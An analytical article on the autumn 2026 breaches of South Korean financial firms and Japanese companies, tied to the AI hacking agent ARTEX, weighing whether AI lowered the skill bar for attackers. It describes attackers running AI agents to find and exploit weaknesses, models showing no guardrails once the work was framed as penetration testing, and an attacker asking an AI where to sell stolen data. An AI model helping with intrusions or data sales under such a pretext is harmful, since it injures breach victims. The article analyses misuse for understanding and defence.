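# Do the 2026 hacks in Japan and South Korea show that AI lowers the bar for cybercriminals?

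## The attacks in Japan and South Korea and the tool they share

In the autumn of 2026, hackers broke into dozens of South Korean financial firms and many Japanese companies, gaining access to tens of millions of personal records. The South Korean victims were banks, small lenders, payment firms and cryptocurrency businesses. The Japanese victims ranged from a stockbroker to a karaoke chain. Investigators looking into the attacks on each country found ARTEX, an AI hacking tool from China, on servers that attackers had used.

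The attacks soon became evidence in a debate about AI and crime. In early October South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that amateur hackers can now "use AI to breach systems with ease even without specialised skills", as Sim and Teo (2026) reported in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. Security experts made a similar argument that month. A breach supports that claim only if the intruder used AI. There is direct evidence of this for some of the South Korean intrusions, but the first reports on several of the best-known Japanese breaches contained none.

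### What ARTEX is

Companies often pay specialists for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The same tools work without permission, so thieves can also use a program built for testers.

One weakness testers look for is SQL injection. A website that keeps customer records in a database sends it commands in a language called SQL. If the site passes on whatever a visitor types into a search box or login form without checking it, the visitor can slip in SQL commands, and the database may return records the visitor has no right to see. The attack is old and well understood, but finding a vulnerable site and getting data out of it used to take some training.

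A language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text, including computer code. It becomes an AI agent when someone runs it in a loop with software tools. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next step. An agent for penetration testing can probe a website, read the error message and try something else, without human input between steps.

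A Chinese security engineer wrote ARTEX, an open-source AI agent for penetration testing, to help organisations find weaknesses in their networks. It has no language model of its own, so the user connects one or more, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek. Because the code was public, users could also change the agent's role, tools and order of work, as 정 (2026) explained in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* for the South Korean news site iNews24. ARTEX had won a Chinese competition in September for AI agents that attack and defend networks.

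Both identifications of ARTEX are based on evidence from attack servers, the often rented computers from which attackers run their tools. The US cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike reported on 7 October that an unidentified attacker, probably a Chinese speaker, had used ARTEX against several South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ, the cybersecurity arm of the internet conglomerate GMO, published the Japanese finding on 19 October in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026).

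By then the original was no longer available. After the first press reports, the developer added terms of use that forbade break-ins and data theft. AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that the developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, citing its misuse, and said there would be no further versions. The FBI has since warned that altered versions and a paid edition remain in use, and that one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer that runs it, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

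### South Korea: from one bank to 37 firms

Shinhan Bank was the first to report a breach, on 30 September. An outsider had bypassed the authentication on a service for loan agents and taken data on about 25,000 customers (The News International, *South Korea bank data breach*, 2026). Two days later, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank reported breaches affecting 119 and 89 customers respectively (Lee, *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). President Lee ordered an investigation on 4 October. On 6 October, the financial authorities issued a consumer alert and began a month-long effort to prevent fraud using the stolen data (Jun, *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*, 2026).

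On 14 October South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), put the number of breached firms at 16, up from seven in the first reports. Park (2026) named them all in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*: four commercial banks (Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana and BNK Busan), four savings banks, two credit finance companies, two online investment firms, two cryptocurrency businesses, an electronic finance provider and the federation of community credit cooperatives. About 100,000 records had leaked, including names, contact details and resident registration numbers (national identity numbers).

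The FSC spoke of suspected AI-driven attacks, but it had not tied the 16 firms to one attacker. 도 (2026) reported the same day in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* that regulators were still investigating whether the incidents were connected, whether the same person or group was behind them and whether AI had played a part. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that police were also unsure whether they were looking for an individual or an organised group. It is also unclear how many of the 16 firms were hit by the attacker CrowdStrike described. The compromised systems in CrowdStrike's account included one bank's loan inquiry service for brokers and another bank's mobile work system for employees. The loan inquiry service sounds a lot like the one through which Shinhan lost its data, but The Korea Times did not name either bank.

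On 22 October, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) put the count at 16 and the number of people affected at roughly 100,000, where Park had given 100,000 records. People and records are easy to confuse, but one customer can have several records. A week later, the number of firms with a confirmed intrusion had reached 20, according to *금융사 4곳 중 1곳 보안 '미흡'…연쇄 해킹에 취약점 '줄줄이'* (김, 2026).

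The count then nearly doubled, with the FSC announcing on 5 November that there had been 40 incidents at 37 firms since 30 September, exposing more than 470,000 records (The Korea Times, *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms*, 2026). Part of the increase may reflect a change in definition, since the new figure counted incidents that firms had reported and the previous one counted confirmed intrusions. The number of commercial banks stayed at four, and the growth came mostly from smaller and less familiar businesses. *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (도, 2026) listed ten electronic finance firms, compared with one in Park's list, as well as five investment firms and three insurers. Firms added to the count later were not necessarily attacked later, because in October the regulators had begun using the attackers' internet addresses to search for intrusions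 that firms had missed.

Reports of what leaked conflict. The Korea Times reported that the data did not include names, national identity numbers or bank account numbers. Another report said that all three were common in the data, but that regulators had not found account passwords or other data that would allow fraudulent payments. The second version is more believable, because the FSC had already acknowledged in October that the leaked data included names and resident registration numbers.

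Some of the intruders also stole a total of about 1 billion won ($745,000) from accounts in which small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment firms and online lenders pool their customers' funds. Regulators had found no individual customer who lost money.

The regulators ordered checks at about 580 firms. During these checks, on 9 November, the Financial Security Institute discovered a breach of its own. The institute assesses the security of financial firms, and the leak reportedly came from the website it uses for those assessments. The intruder may now have some of what firms told the institute about their defences, according to The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026). That information could be more useful than a customer list to anyone planning another attack on a bank.

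### Japan: many breaches, with several causes

Japan's wave has no single first case. Sim and Teo noted that by early October companies had reported more than 600 cyber incidents in 2026, already more than in all of 2025. From September, the announcements came close together. Toshio Nawa, a researcher at Japan's Institute of Information Security, urged caution about what that meant in ＠IT's *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (2026). He pointed out that some companies were disclosing older intrusions they had only just uncovered, and that one breach at a contractor can lead many of its clients to make announcements.

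Daiwa Securities, a large stockbroker, was exposed through a contractor. It announced on 5 October that about 220,000 records on some 110,000 customers, with names and securities account numbers, might have leaked. The intruder entered the systems of the contractor that handles Daiwa's online enquiries, not Daiwa's own, between the night of 2 October and the following day, according to News On Japan's *Daiwa Securities Says 220,000 Customer Records May Have Leaked*. The contractor, Scala Communications, also lost 100,000 records belonging to Citizen Watch. An intrusion at another vendor, Arcadia, affected nearly 800 organisations, including at least 111 municipalities that rely on it to send disaster alerts.

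Other Japanese cases involved ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. IDC Frontier, a cloud computing subsidiary of SoftBank, said on 7 October that such an attack had disabled services for 495 companies and local governments. The frozen food distributor Nissui had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners, and the websites of Ibaraki prefecture and its police headquarters went down. SoftBank therefore counts as a victim because of an outage at a subsidiary, which is a different kind of harm from the theft of customer data. On 9 October Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, called the situation a "national cyberspace emergency".

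The largest thefts hit consumer businesses, which hold contact details for everyone who has ever installed their app or joined their loyalty scheme. In the cases public by 5 October, the intruders had mostly taken names, email addresses, phone numbers and membership numbers, according to The Express Tribune's *Data of over 10M customers exposed in cyberattacks on Japanese firms* (2026). At least one intruder also profited directly, exchanging members' reward points worth about 2.9 million yen ($18,000) for gift card codes at GMO Research & AI, a survey company in the same group as the firm that later found ARTEX.

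Xinhua's *Japan hit by string of cyberattacks, data breaches affecting millions* (2026) covered five of the disclosures, including Daiwa's, and on 6 October found no indication of a common attack. But on 19 October GMO announced that it had found ARTEX on a server targeting about 20 Japanese companies, and had then found six more servers from which attackers were using AI against Japanese targets. Eight of the targeted companies had disclosed breaches in September or October, as eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) also reported. On 23 October JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, added the misuse of AI penetration-testing tools to its public alert on the wave of attacks, according to 春夏冬's *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起* (2026).

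An AI link is likely for those eight companies but not certain, because one attacker may have targeted a company and a different one stolen its data. Nor does the link to these eight show that AI was involved in every breach Japanese companies announced that autumn.

The table lists the main named victims in both countries. "None reported" is based on early accounts of a breach, and later findings may differ.

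| Victim | Made public (2026) | What the attack exposed or disrupted | Public link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan Bank | 30 September | Data on about 25,000 customers | Suspected; the way in resembles a system that CrowdStrike described |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 2 October | Data on 119 customers | Suspected |
| Hana Bank | 2 October | Data on 89 customers | Suspected |
| Financial Security Institute | 10 November | Firms' security assessments, possibly | None reported |
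| Daiwa Securities | 5 October | About 220,000 records, through a contractor | None reported |
| GMO Research & AI | 5 October | Up to 948,500 member records | None reported |
| Monogatari (Yakiniku King restaurants) | 5 October | 10.78 million customer records | None reported |
| Osaka Metropolitan University | 5 October | Data on at least 130,000 students and teachers; about 500 servers down | None reported; suspected ransomware |
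| Mr. Max (discount stores) | 6 October | Data on up to 1.7 million customers | None reported |
| IDC Frontier (SoftBank) | 7 October | Services for 495 clients | None reported; ransomware |
| Sourcenext (software) | By 16 October | 22.51 million customer records | Unclear |
| Skyticket (travel booking) | By 16 October | 14.64 million customer records | Unclear |
| Burger King | By 16 October | 11.18 million customer records | Unclear |
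| Big Echo (karaoke) | By 16 October | 8.72 million customer records | Unclear |

Sim and Teo include the four companies marked "unclear" in their account of a surge in AI-powered attacks, but they describe the surge as a whole and make no finding about any one of these companies. The size of a breach doesn't show whether AI was used either. The South Korean banks, where the suspicion of AI is strongest, lost data on far fewer people than the Japanese restaurant chains did.

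Japanese disclosures continued after the October findings. In mid-November the online broker Rakuten Securities was dealing with a data breach. *1.68 M. Customer Asset Data Sets Exposed at Rakuten Securities* (Nippon.com, 2026) gives the damage known by 25 November as 1.68 million sets of customer asset data. *Rakuten Securities Eyes Compensation for Data Breach Victims* (2026) reports that the company was considering compensation on 4 December. The breach became news a month after GMO's announcement, so Rakuten Securities is presumably not one of the eight companies that GMO had matched to its list of targets.

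## What it would mean for AI to lower the bar

On 9 October 2026, Reuters set out the case that AI is making cybercrime easier for people with little skill. The Straits Times ran the article as *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026). The headline is firmer than the text, which opens with experts' view that the attacks highlight how AI "may be" lowering the bar. The reporters add that the authorities were still investigating whether and how attackers had used AI in many of the breaches.

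Three experts supply most of the argument. Their claims are easy to run together, but they concern different attackers and different effects of AI.

### What the experts claimed

Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security firm S&J, took the rise in incidents in Japan as a sign that attackers had crossed a threshold in "effort, motivation and technical capability". He also said that AI had largely erased the language barrier and other obstacles that once hindered foreign hackers, and he compared the attacks to carpet bombing. None of this is specifically about beginners. Attackers whose technical capability has risen may already have been skilled, and the comparison to carpet bombing refers to the number of attacks.

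Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team that tracks attackers, described the capabilities of the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks as effective though "not terribly sophisticated". CrowdStrike also said that this person would probably not have been able to carry out the campaign without AI. That statement is the closest the article comes to the claim in its headline, and it covers only one attacker.

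CrowdStrike also thought the case mattered because of the attacker's speed. On a call with reporters on 8 October, Meyers said that AI had allowed one person to go after many targets in a very short time, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). The company's written report had made the same point a day earlier. It also described the attacker as using AI "alongside traditional offensive capabilities", as quoted in Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). That phrase could mean ordinary hacking software or ordinary hacking ability, and only the second would count against the idea that the attacker was a beginner. In a later interview with Moon, Meyers credited AI with all of the skilled work and blamed poor security for its success.

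Choi Kyoungjin, who directs the Center for AI, Data and Policy at Gachon University near Seoul, made the most general claim. He said that ordinary users with bad intentions can now ask a general-purpose model to look for weaknesses, and that it will do much of the work. He did not say that ordinary users had carried out the attacks in either country.

### The argument step by step

Put together, these remarks suggest an argument that none of the three made in full:

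1. The attackers had little technical skill.
2. They used AI.
3. The AI did the parts of the work that require skill.
4. Without AI, the attackers would have failed.
5. All this holds for the wave of attacks, and not only for one person.

If all five statements are true, AI lowered the bar, and the attacks in Japan and South Korea show it.

Investigators can sometimes observe the use of AI directly. If they recover a session record, the saved exchange between a user and an AI agent, they can see which tasks the AI did. They have to infer the user's skill from how the user behaves. It is harder still to determine whether the attacker would have failed without AI, because investigators cannot observe the same attack attempted without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that better results among people who use AI do not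 by themselves establish that AI caused the improvement. An attacker who leaves every step to an AI agent may still have been able to do the job by hand.

The largest step is from one person to the whole wave. CrowdStrike judged the skill of one suspect, but the wave hit many South Korean financial firms and a long list of Japanese companies, some of which suffered ransomware attacks or a breach at a contractor. Someone who rejects that step can still accept that AI lowered the bar for at least one person who then broke into several financial firms. That would be important, but it would not explain what happened in Japan.

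### Defining uplift

Researchers call the help that AI gives to an attacker "uplift", though they do not agree on what the word covers. As *Principles and Guidelines* notes, the research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and another. A definition suited to the hacks has to compare an attacker who has AI with the same attacker without it:

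uplift = P(success | skill, AI) − P(success | same skill, other tools)

Here P(success | skill, AI) is the probability that an attack succeeds when the attacker has a given level of skill and access to AI. The second term is the probability for an equally skilled attacker without AI who can still use everything else available, such as search engines, hacking forums and free software. Leaving out those other resources would make AI look more important than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company's safety framework in which only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools" counts. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) likewise focuses on AI's "marginal" risk, meaning what AI adds to traditional attack methods.

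AI lowers the bar when an attacker with little skill would have almost no chance of succeeding without it but has a real chance with it. AI also helps an expert whose chances go from good to very good, but that does not lower the bar for anyone else.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats an attacker's probability of success as dependent on how long they have spent on the attempt. A beginner who could not break into a bank this weekend might manage it after a year of study, so a comparison of attackers with and without AI should give both the same amount of time. Speed and skill are also related, because if AI turns a year of learning into a weekend, it lowers the bar for people who would otherwise have given up in the first month.

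The difference between speed and skill is clearer for attackers who are already skilled. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divided the uplift AI gives attackers into three kinds. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims. They measured efficacy uplift as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. A result can give a different impression as a ratio than as a difference. For example, a rise from one chance in a thousand to one in a hundred is a tenfold increase, but less than one percentage point.

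The formula for volume uplift multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes, and compares the result with and without AI. Uplift can double because twice as many people are hacking or because the same people are working twice as fast. Only an increase in the number of attackers would suggest a lower bar, and we can't tell from a count of attacks which of the two happened.

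Murray and colleagues also found that AI can increase the number of attacks without making each one more likely to succeed. They modelled nine kinds of attack, with attackers ranked from level one (amateurs) to level five (the most capable state institutions). For data breaches by level-two attackers, they estimated that the AI of late 2025 produced one of the largest increases in the number of attacks but no improvement in the chance of success. These estimates are weak evidence about 2026, because they came mostly from language models simulating security experts and concern AI systems that are now a year old. But most of the intruders in Japan and South Korea stole customer data, so the result is a reason not to assume that a rise in thefts means attackers have become more capable.

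A beginner can look skilled just by attacking many companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a beginner has a 2% chance of breaking into any one company. If the beginner uses an agent to try 100 companies, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, even though the beginner is no better at attacking any given company. Whether that counts as lowering the bar depends on whether "success" means breaking into a chosen target or breaking in somewhere. The second may matter more to the public.

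A lower bar could also reduce the share of attacks that succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents a model in which AI attracts less skilled people to the most difficult kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail, so the added attempts succeed less often than those of the experts already at work. A lower bar therefore won't necessarily show up as a higher success rate.

Some of the signs that experts have pointed to in Japan concern effort more than skill. Takashi Yoshikawa, a malware analyst at the Japanese security firm Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions, wrote in Toyo Keizai Online on 30 October that the victims included a library's catalogue search and a seat management system for sightseeing trains. Attackers would rarely have bothered with such targets before because they held little worth stealing, and Yoshikawa saw AI as one likely reason for the change. If he is right,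 AI has made attacks take so little effort that even low-value targets are worth attacking, which would help experienced criminals too.

Miwa's view that AI has removed the language barrier is shared by another writer in Toyo Keizai Online, who on 20 October made it the main explanation for the surge. It is a good explanation for more convincing scam emails in Japanese, but a weaker one for SQL injection, because databases accept the same commands in any country. Language still matters there to some extent, since an intruder has to find the right page and understand what the database holds. AI has therefore helped skilled foreign hackers who can now work in Japanese, but they are not the "criminals with limited technical skills" in the Reuters article.

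### Measuring uplift

Researchers can measure uplift by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for a penetration test and paired them mainly by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected to a DeepSeek model. The other had the same computer and eight hours, but no language model. They all attacked identical copies of a network in which only the outermost part was reachable from outside.

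The participants with AI found more genuine weaknesses and reached more machines, and more of them found weaknesses on machines inside the network. The highest individual score went to someone working without AI, and the same AI, working alone, failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. The pairing holds skill constant, as the definition of uplift requires, but a better result for the group as a whole does not prove that its least experienced members could do what they could not do before.

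Investigators have no comparison group for the autumn attacks, meaning equally skilled intruders who tried the same banks in the same week without AI. They have to work backwards from the evidence the attackers left behind and consider what else could have produced it.

### Other explanations for the wave

Skilled criminals may have added AI to their existing tools. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in September that it was safe to assume every threat actor was using AI in some capacity and benefiting from it. His remark, which Reuters included in the same article, fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the headline, because "every threat actor" includes experts. An expert who uses AI to finish a week's work in an afternoon may leave the same software on a server as a beginner would.

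Older tools might also have been enough. People with little training have used free programs that automate SQL injection for about two decades. If such a program could have broken into the same database, AI added little to what the attacker could do, however much of the work it did. However, *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes earlier security automation as mostly following fixed workflows that people had to update by hand, while an AI agent changes its plan as results come in. AI should therefore help most where the attacker had to adapt to an unfamiliar system, and least where the website had a textbook flaw.

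The victims' weak defences may also explain part of the wave. In July, before the autumn attacks, Miwa said that Japanese companies had historically faced fewer attacks and that many therefore lacked adequate defences, which made them attractive targets, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Cyberattacks becoming faster with AI* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, wrote that AI helped hackers to scale up but that old systems and weak security were still key. Weak defences cannot easily explain the timing, since a company with poor security in October was probably no better protected in March. Presumably something changed on the attackers' side, but not necessarily their ability, because word that Japanese companies are easy targets would also attract experienced criminals.

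Finally, the wave may look bigger than it is. Yoshikawa thought attacks had probably risen, but he and Toshio Nawa both cautioned that some of the intrusions companies were announcing were old. Yoshikawa added that some organisations were now announcing small breaches they might once have kept quiet. More disclosure has no bearing on whether the South Korean suspect needed AI, but it weakens the inference from that suspect's case to the wave as a whole.

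These explanations can all be partly true. The South Korean suspect could be a beginner who depended on AI, for instance, while experienced gangs broke into badly protected companies in Japan.

### Which evidence can tell them apart

Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if one explanation is true divided by the probability of finding it if the other is true. A ratio near 1 means the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind.

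Suppose an attacker is either a beginner who depends on AI or an expert who has adopted it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, investigators would find traces of AI on the attack server with probability 0.95 if the attacker is a beginner and 0.90 if the attacker is an expert. They would find records of a user who cannot do basic steps with probability 0.6 for a beginner and 0.1 for an expert. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. The last two columns of the table show the resulting probability that the attacker is a beginner, for someone who started at 50% and for a sceptic who started at 20%.

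| Evidence (invented numbers) | If a beginner | If an expert | Ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of AI on the server | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 21% |
| Records of a user who cannot do basic steps | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 60% |

Kazuhiro Nakanishi, who follows web security at the internet company Akamai, told ITmedia NEWS on 8 October that an outsider cannot establish whether AI played a part in any single incident. He still thought it would be unnatural to assume the attackers had not used it, partly because many of the attacks seemed to chain together several minor weaknesses, which AI does well. If Nakanishi is right that attackers who have such a tool will use it, then finding traces of AI in an attack reveals little about who carried it out.

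Records of a struggling user are much more informative, but they are not conclusive, so the invented probabilities are not 1 and 0. An expert may ask an AI agent an elementary question out of laziness or haste, and a beginner may hand over the whole job in one sentence that reveals no ignorance. Multiplying the two ratios together would count the same evidence twice, because a session record is itself a trace of AI.

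The ratio of 6 applies only to whether the attacker was a beginner or an expert. It is not evidence against the possibility that older tools would have been enough, since a beginner who could have managed with them would seem just as lost from the records. To settle that, investigators would need to know how older tools perform on the same systems, or find that the attacker had tried them and failed.

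Such records are also hard to generalize to the rest of the wave. CrowdStrike could read the South Korean attacker's sessions because, as Coker describes, the files were in open directories on servers the attacker controlled. A more careful intruder would have closed those directories. The attackers whose records researchers can read are therefore probably less skilled, on average, than those whose records they never see.

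## Records recovered from the attacker's servers in the South Korean case

In the South Korean bank attacks, researchers could read some of what the attacker had asked AI to do, whereas most victims of a cyberattack see only what reached their own systems. The main account of these records is CrowdStrike's report *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (7 October 2026). CrowdStrike has not released the files in full, so outsiders depend on the passages it quoted and on what its staff have told reporters.

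### From one address to two servers

Coker reported that CrowdStrike traced all the attacks in the campaign to a single internet address. The computer at that address was running ARTEX and had an open directory, a folder that anyone can read without a password. The folder contained a document in Chinese with instructions for Claude Code on how to carry out penetration testing.

The document mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike believed was the attacker's main server. Open directories there held Claude Code session records, ARTEX configuration files, and memory files, which are notes Claude Code keeps for later sessions. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably used the first server, which had ARTEX on it, to target the South Korean firms, according to The Korea Times.

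The session records are the most useful of these files for judging the attacker's skill, because they contain the attacker's own requests. A configuration file can show which model ARTEX used, but a beginner and an expert might choose the same settings. Writing the instruction document takes some idea of what a penetration test involves, but the attacker could have copied it or asked a model to write it.

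The records are also only useful as evidence if they belong to the person who hacked the banks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), the security news site BleepingComputer reported that the targets in the files overlapped with the firms already named in news of the breaches, which allowed a high-confidence link between the two. A list of targets doesn't prove that every attack succeeded. CrowdStrike found that the campaign had ended in stolen data, but it could not confirm how many organisations the attacker had breached.

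Others suspected ARTEX before CrowdStrike did. By 5 October the news agency Yonhap had reported that a server used in the attacks had a web page whose title included a Chinese phrase associated with the tool. A day later South Korean officials said they believed the attackers had used it (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The claim that ARTEX was involved therefore does not depend on CrowdStrike alone, although Yonhap and CrowdStrike may have been describing the same server, so their findings are not necessarily independent.

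### What ARTEX does and what its user must supply

A user starts ARTEX by typing a goal in ordinary language. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the program turns the goal into commands, divides the work among several specialised agents, and needs little further human input. The agents map the target's systems, look for weaknesses and try to exploit what they find. Once inside, they search for passwords, accounts and data.

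In a later espionage campaign, the agents also shared what they had learned with each other and switched to another route when something blocked them, according to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026). The FBI knew of intrusions that had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours.

A beginner would once have had to learn how to do much of this work. Lee (2026) explained in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* that hackers used to test defences by hand, identify the weak points and work out how to exploit them. An agent can also test dull systems thoroughly. The FBI thought ARTEX was especially good at finding and exploiting systems that get less attention from security staff, such as partner portals, employee apps and sales-support systems. The attacker in South Korea compromised brokers' and employees' systems, which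 fit that pattern.

The user still has to provide several things, starting with the targets. ARTEX did not decide to attack South Korean banks.

The user also needs a server. ARTEX runs on the attacker's computer, not the victim's, and users have to host their own web console, the page from which they control it. Renting a server and installing open-source software on it is routine for a programmer or a keen hobbyist, but it would be a real obstacle for someone who has only used AI chatbots.

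Access to a language model also costs money. CrowdStrike assesses that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. Agents use a lot of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge. One intrusion in the espionage campaign used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. On 21 October CrowdStrike published a study of four attackers who used AI agents, two of them with quite simple software. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that those two still broke into "numerous organizations", and that CrowdStrike concluded the main obstacle to a bigger campaign was the token budget, not the engineering. If that is right, an attacker can now pay for some of what used to require training.

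Many models refuse to help with break-ins, but ARTEX users seem to have had little trouble finding one that would. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on attacker-controlled ARTEX servers, because they were capable, fairly cheap, and had no observable guardrails when users presented the work as penetration testing.

Finally, a thief needs buyers for the data. The records stolen from Shinhan included customers' annual incomes and loan limits, which would be valuable to loan scammers. But ARTEX does not provide buyers, and the attacker had to ask an AI model where to look for them.

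### The tool's release, withdrawal and spread

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in July 2026, less than three months before the attacks on the banks began. According to the FBI, criminals and other hostile users had started using it by August at the latest. Claims Journal reported that the project's page described ARTEX as a tool for personal learning, code research and local testing, and told users not to try it on live systems.

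The developer ended the project in a statement on 8 October, opposing any illegal use of the software and denying responsibility for such use. The developer did not directly address the attacks on South Korean banks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).

By then it was too late to take the code back. Someone posted an English translation on GitHub the same day. Researchers later found publicly visible ARTEX consoles at 8,427 addresses in internet scans from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after the developer had removed the original, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

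Two smaller figures from early November are probably consistent with the total of 8,427 exposed consoles. The FBI cited more than 1,600, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* counted over 1,400. Those seem to be snapshots, while the total covers almost six months, and half of those consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less.

Many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, and a console that moves to a new address counts twice, so the surge isn't evidence of thousands of new criminals. TechRadar reported that at least a tenth of the consoles in the smaller count were running alongside other malicious tools. Those tools are a better sign of criminal use, although testers also keep attack software on their servers.

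Only 831 of the addresses date from before the removal, so the attacker in South Korea was using ARTEX when few others were. The tool had won a competition in September, and the attacker may simply have read about that. But somebody who picks up a new penetration-testing tool within weeks probably follows the security world fairly closely.

### Which model did what

Many headlines about the case named Claude, but the public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic's model broke into the banks. Claude Code can also run on other companies' models, and this attacker used it that way at least some of the time.

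| Program | Model | What the attacker reportedly used it for |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | DeepSeek v4.1-flash, as the main model | Finding weaknesses and breaking into particular services |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the American model Grok 4.6 | "Additional" sessions, tasks not specified |
| Claude Code | Described as Claude | Asking where to sell Korean data; writing a CV |

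According to Coker, the attacker relied mainly on ARTEX to find vulnerabilities and compromise services. DeepSeek was the main model behind ARTEX.

Claude Code's role is less clear. The Chinese instruction document suggests that the attacker also wanted to use it for penetration testing, so it may have contributed to some of the intrusions. If it did, it could have been running on GLM, Grok or Claude. Bot Mutiny pointed out that BleepingComputer did not specify which model the remaining Claude Code sessions used.

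Even the last row of the table is somewhat doubtful. CrowdStrike said that the attacker had asked "Claude" about groups that sell Korean data on Telegram, a messaging app popular with data thieves. But people often use that name loosely for Claude Code, whichever model is answering. The published evidence shows at most that the attacker's tools included Anthropic's program and that Anthropic's model may have answered questions about selling the data. It is unknown whether the model also helped with a break-in.

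Anthropic might be able to settle this by checking its records for the attacker's requests. It did not respond to a Reuters request for comment, and BleepingComputer's article included no response from the company.

The model's price matters more than its brand in judging whether AI lowers the bar for cybercriminals. The attacker mainly used a cheap model that anyone could get through a reseller, and stricter safeguards at Anthropic would not have cut off access to it.

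### The suspect and the official investigation

The attacker also asked Claude Code to write a CV for a security researcher. The request included an age of 26, a university education, contact details and a home in Guangdong province in southern China. CrowdStrike thought these details were probably the attacker's own.

The personal details do not quite fit together. The attacker had earlier given a date of birth in 2007, which would make this person 18 or 19. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike said it could not firmly link the details to the attacker, and that South Korean authorities had not identified anyone by 8 October. The CV might be the attacker's own, one prepared as a favour for a friend, or made up.

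CrowdStrike had "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. When a Korean reporter asked for a percentage, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers was reluctant to give one but said that "moderate" means 50% or more (방, 2026, *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적*). The company inferred the language from the attacker's Chinese prompts and choice of a Chinese tool. The choice of tool was better evidence in September, before the English translation came out, but it would be poor evidence today because an English version is easy to find.

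The confidence level applies to language and motive. Meyers also judged that the attacker had little skill, but he gave no confidence level for that view in the interviews and briefings that reporters quoted.

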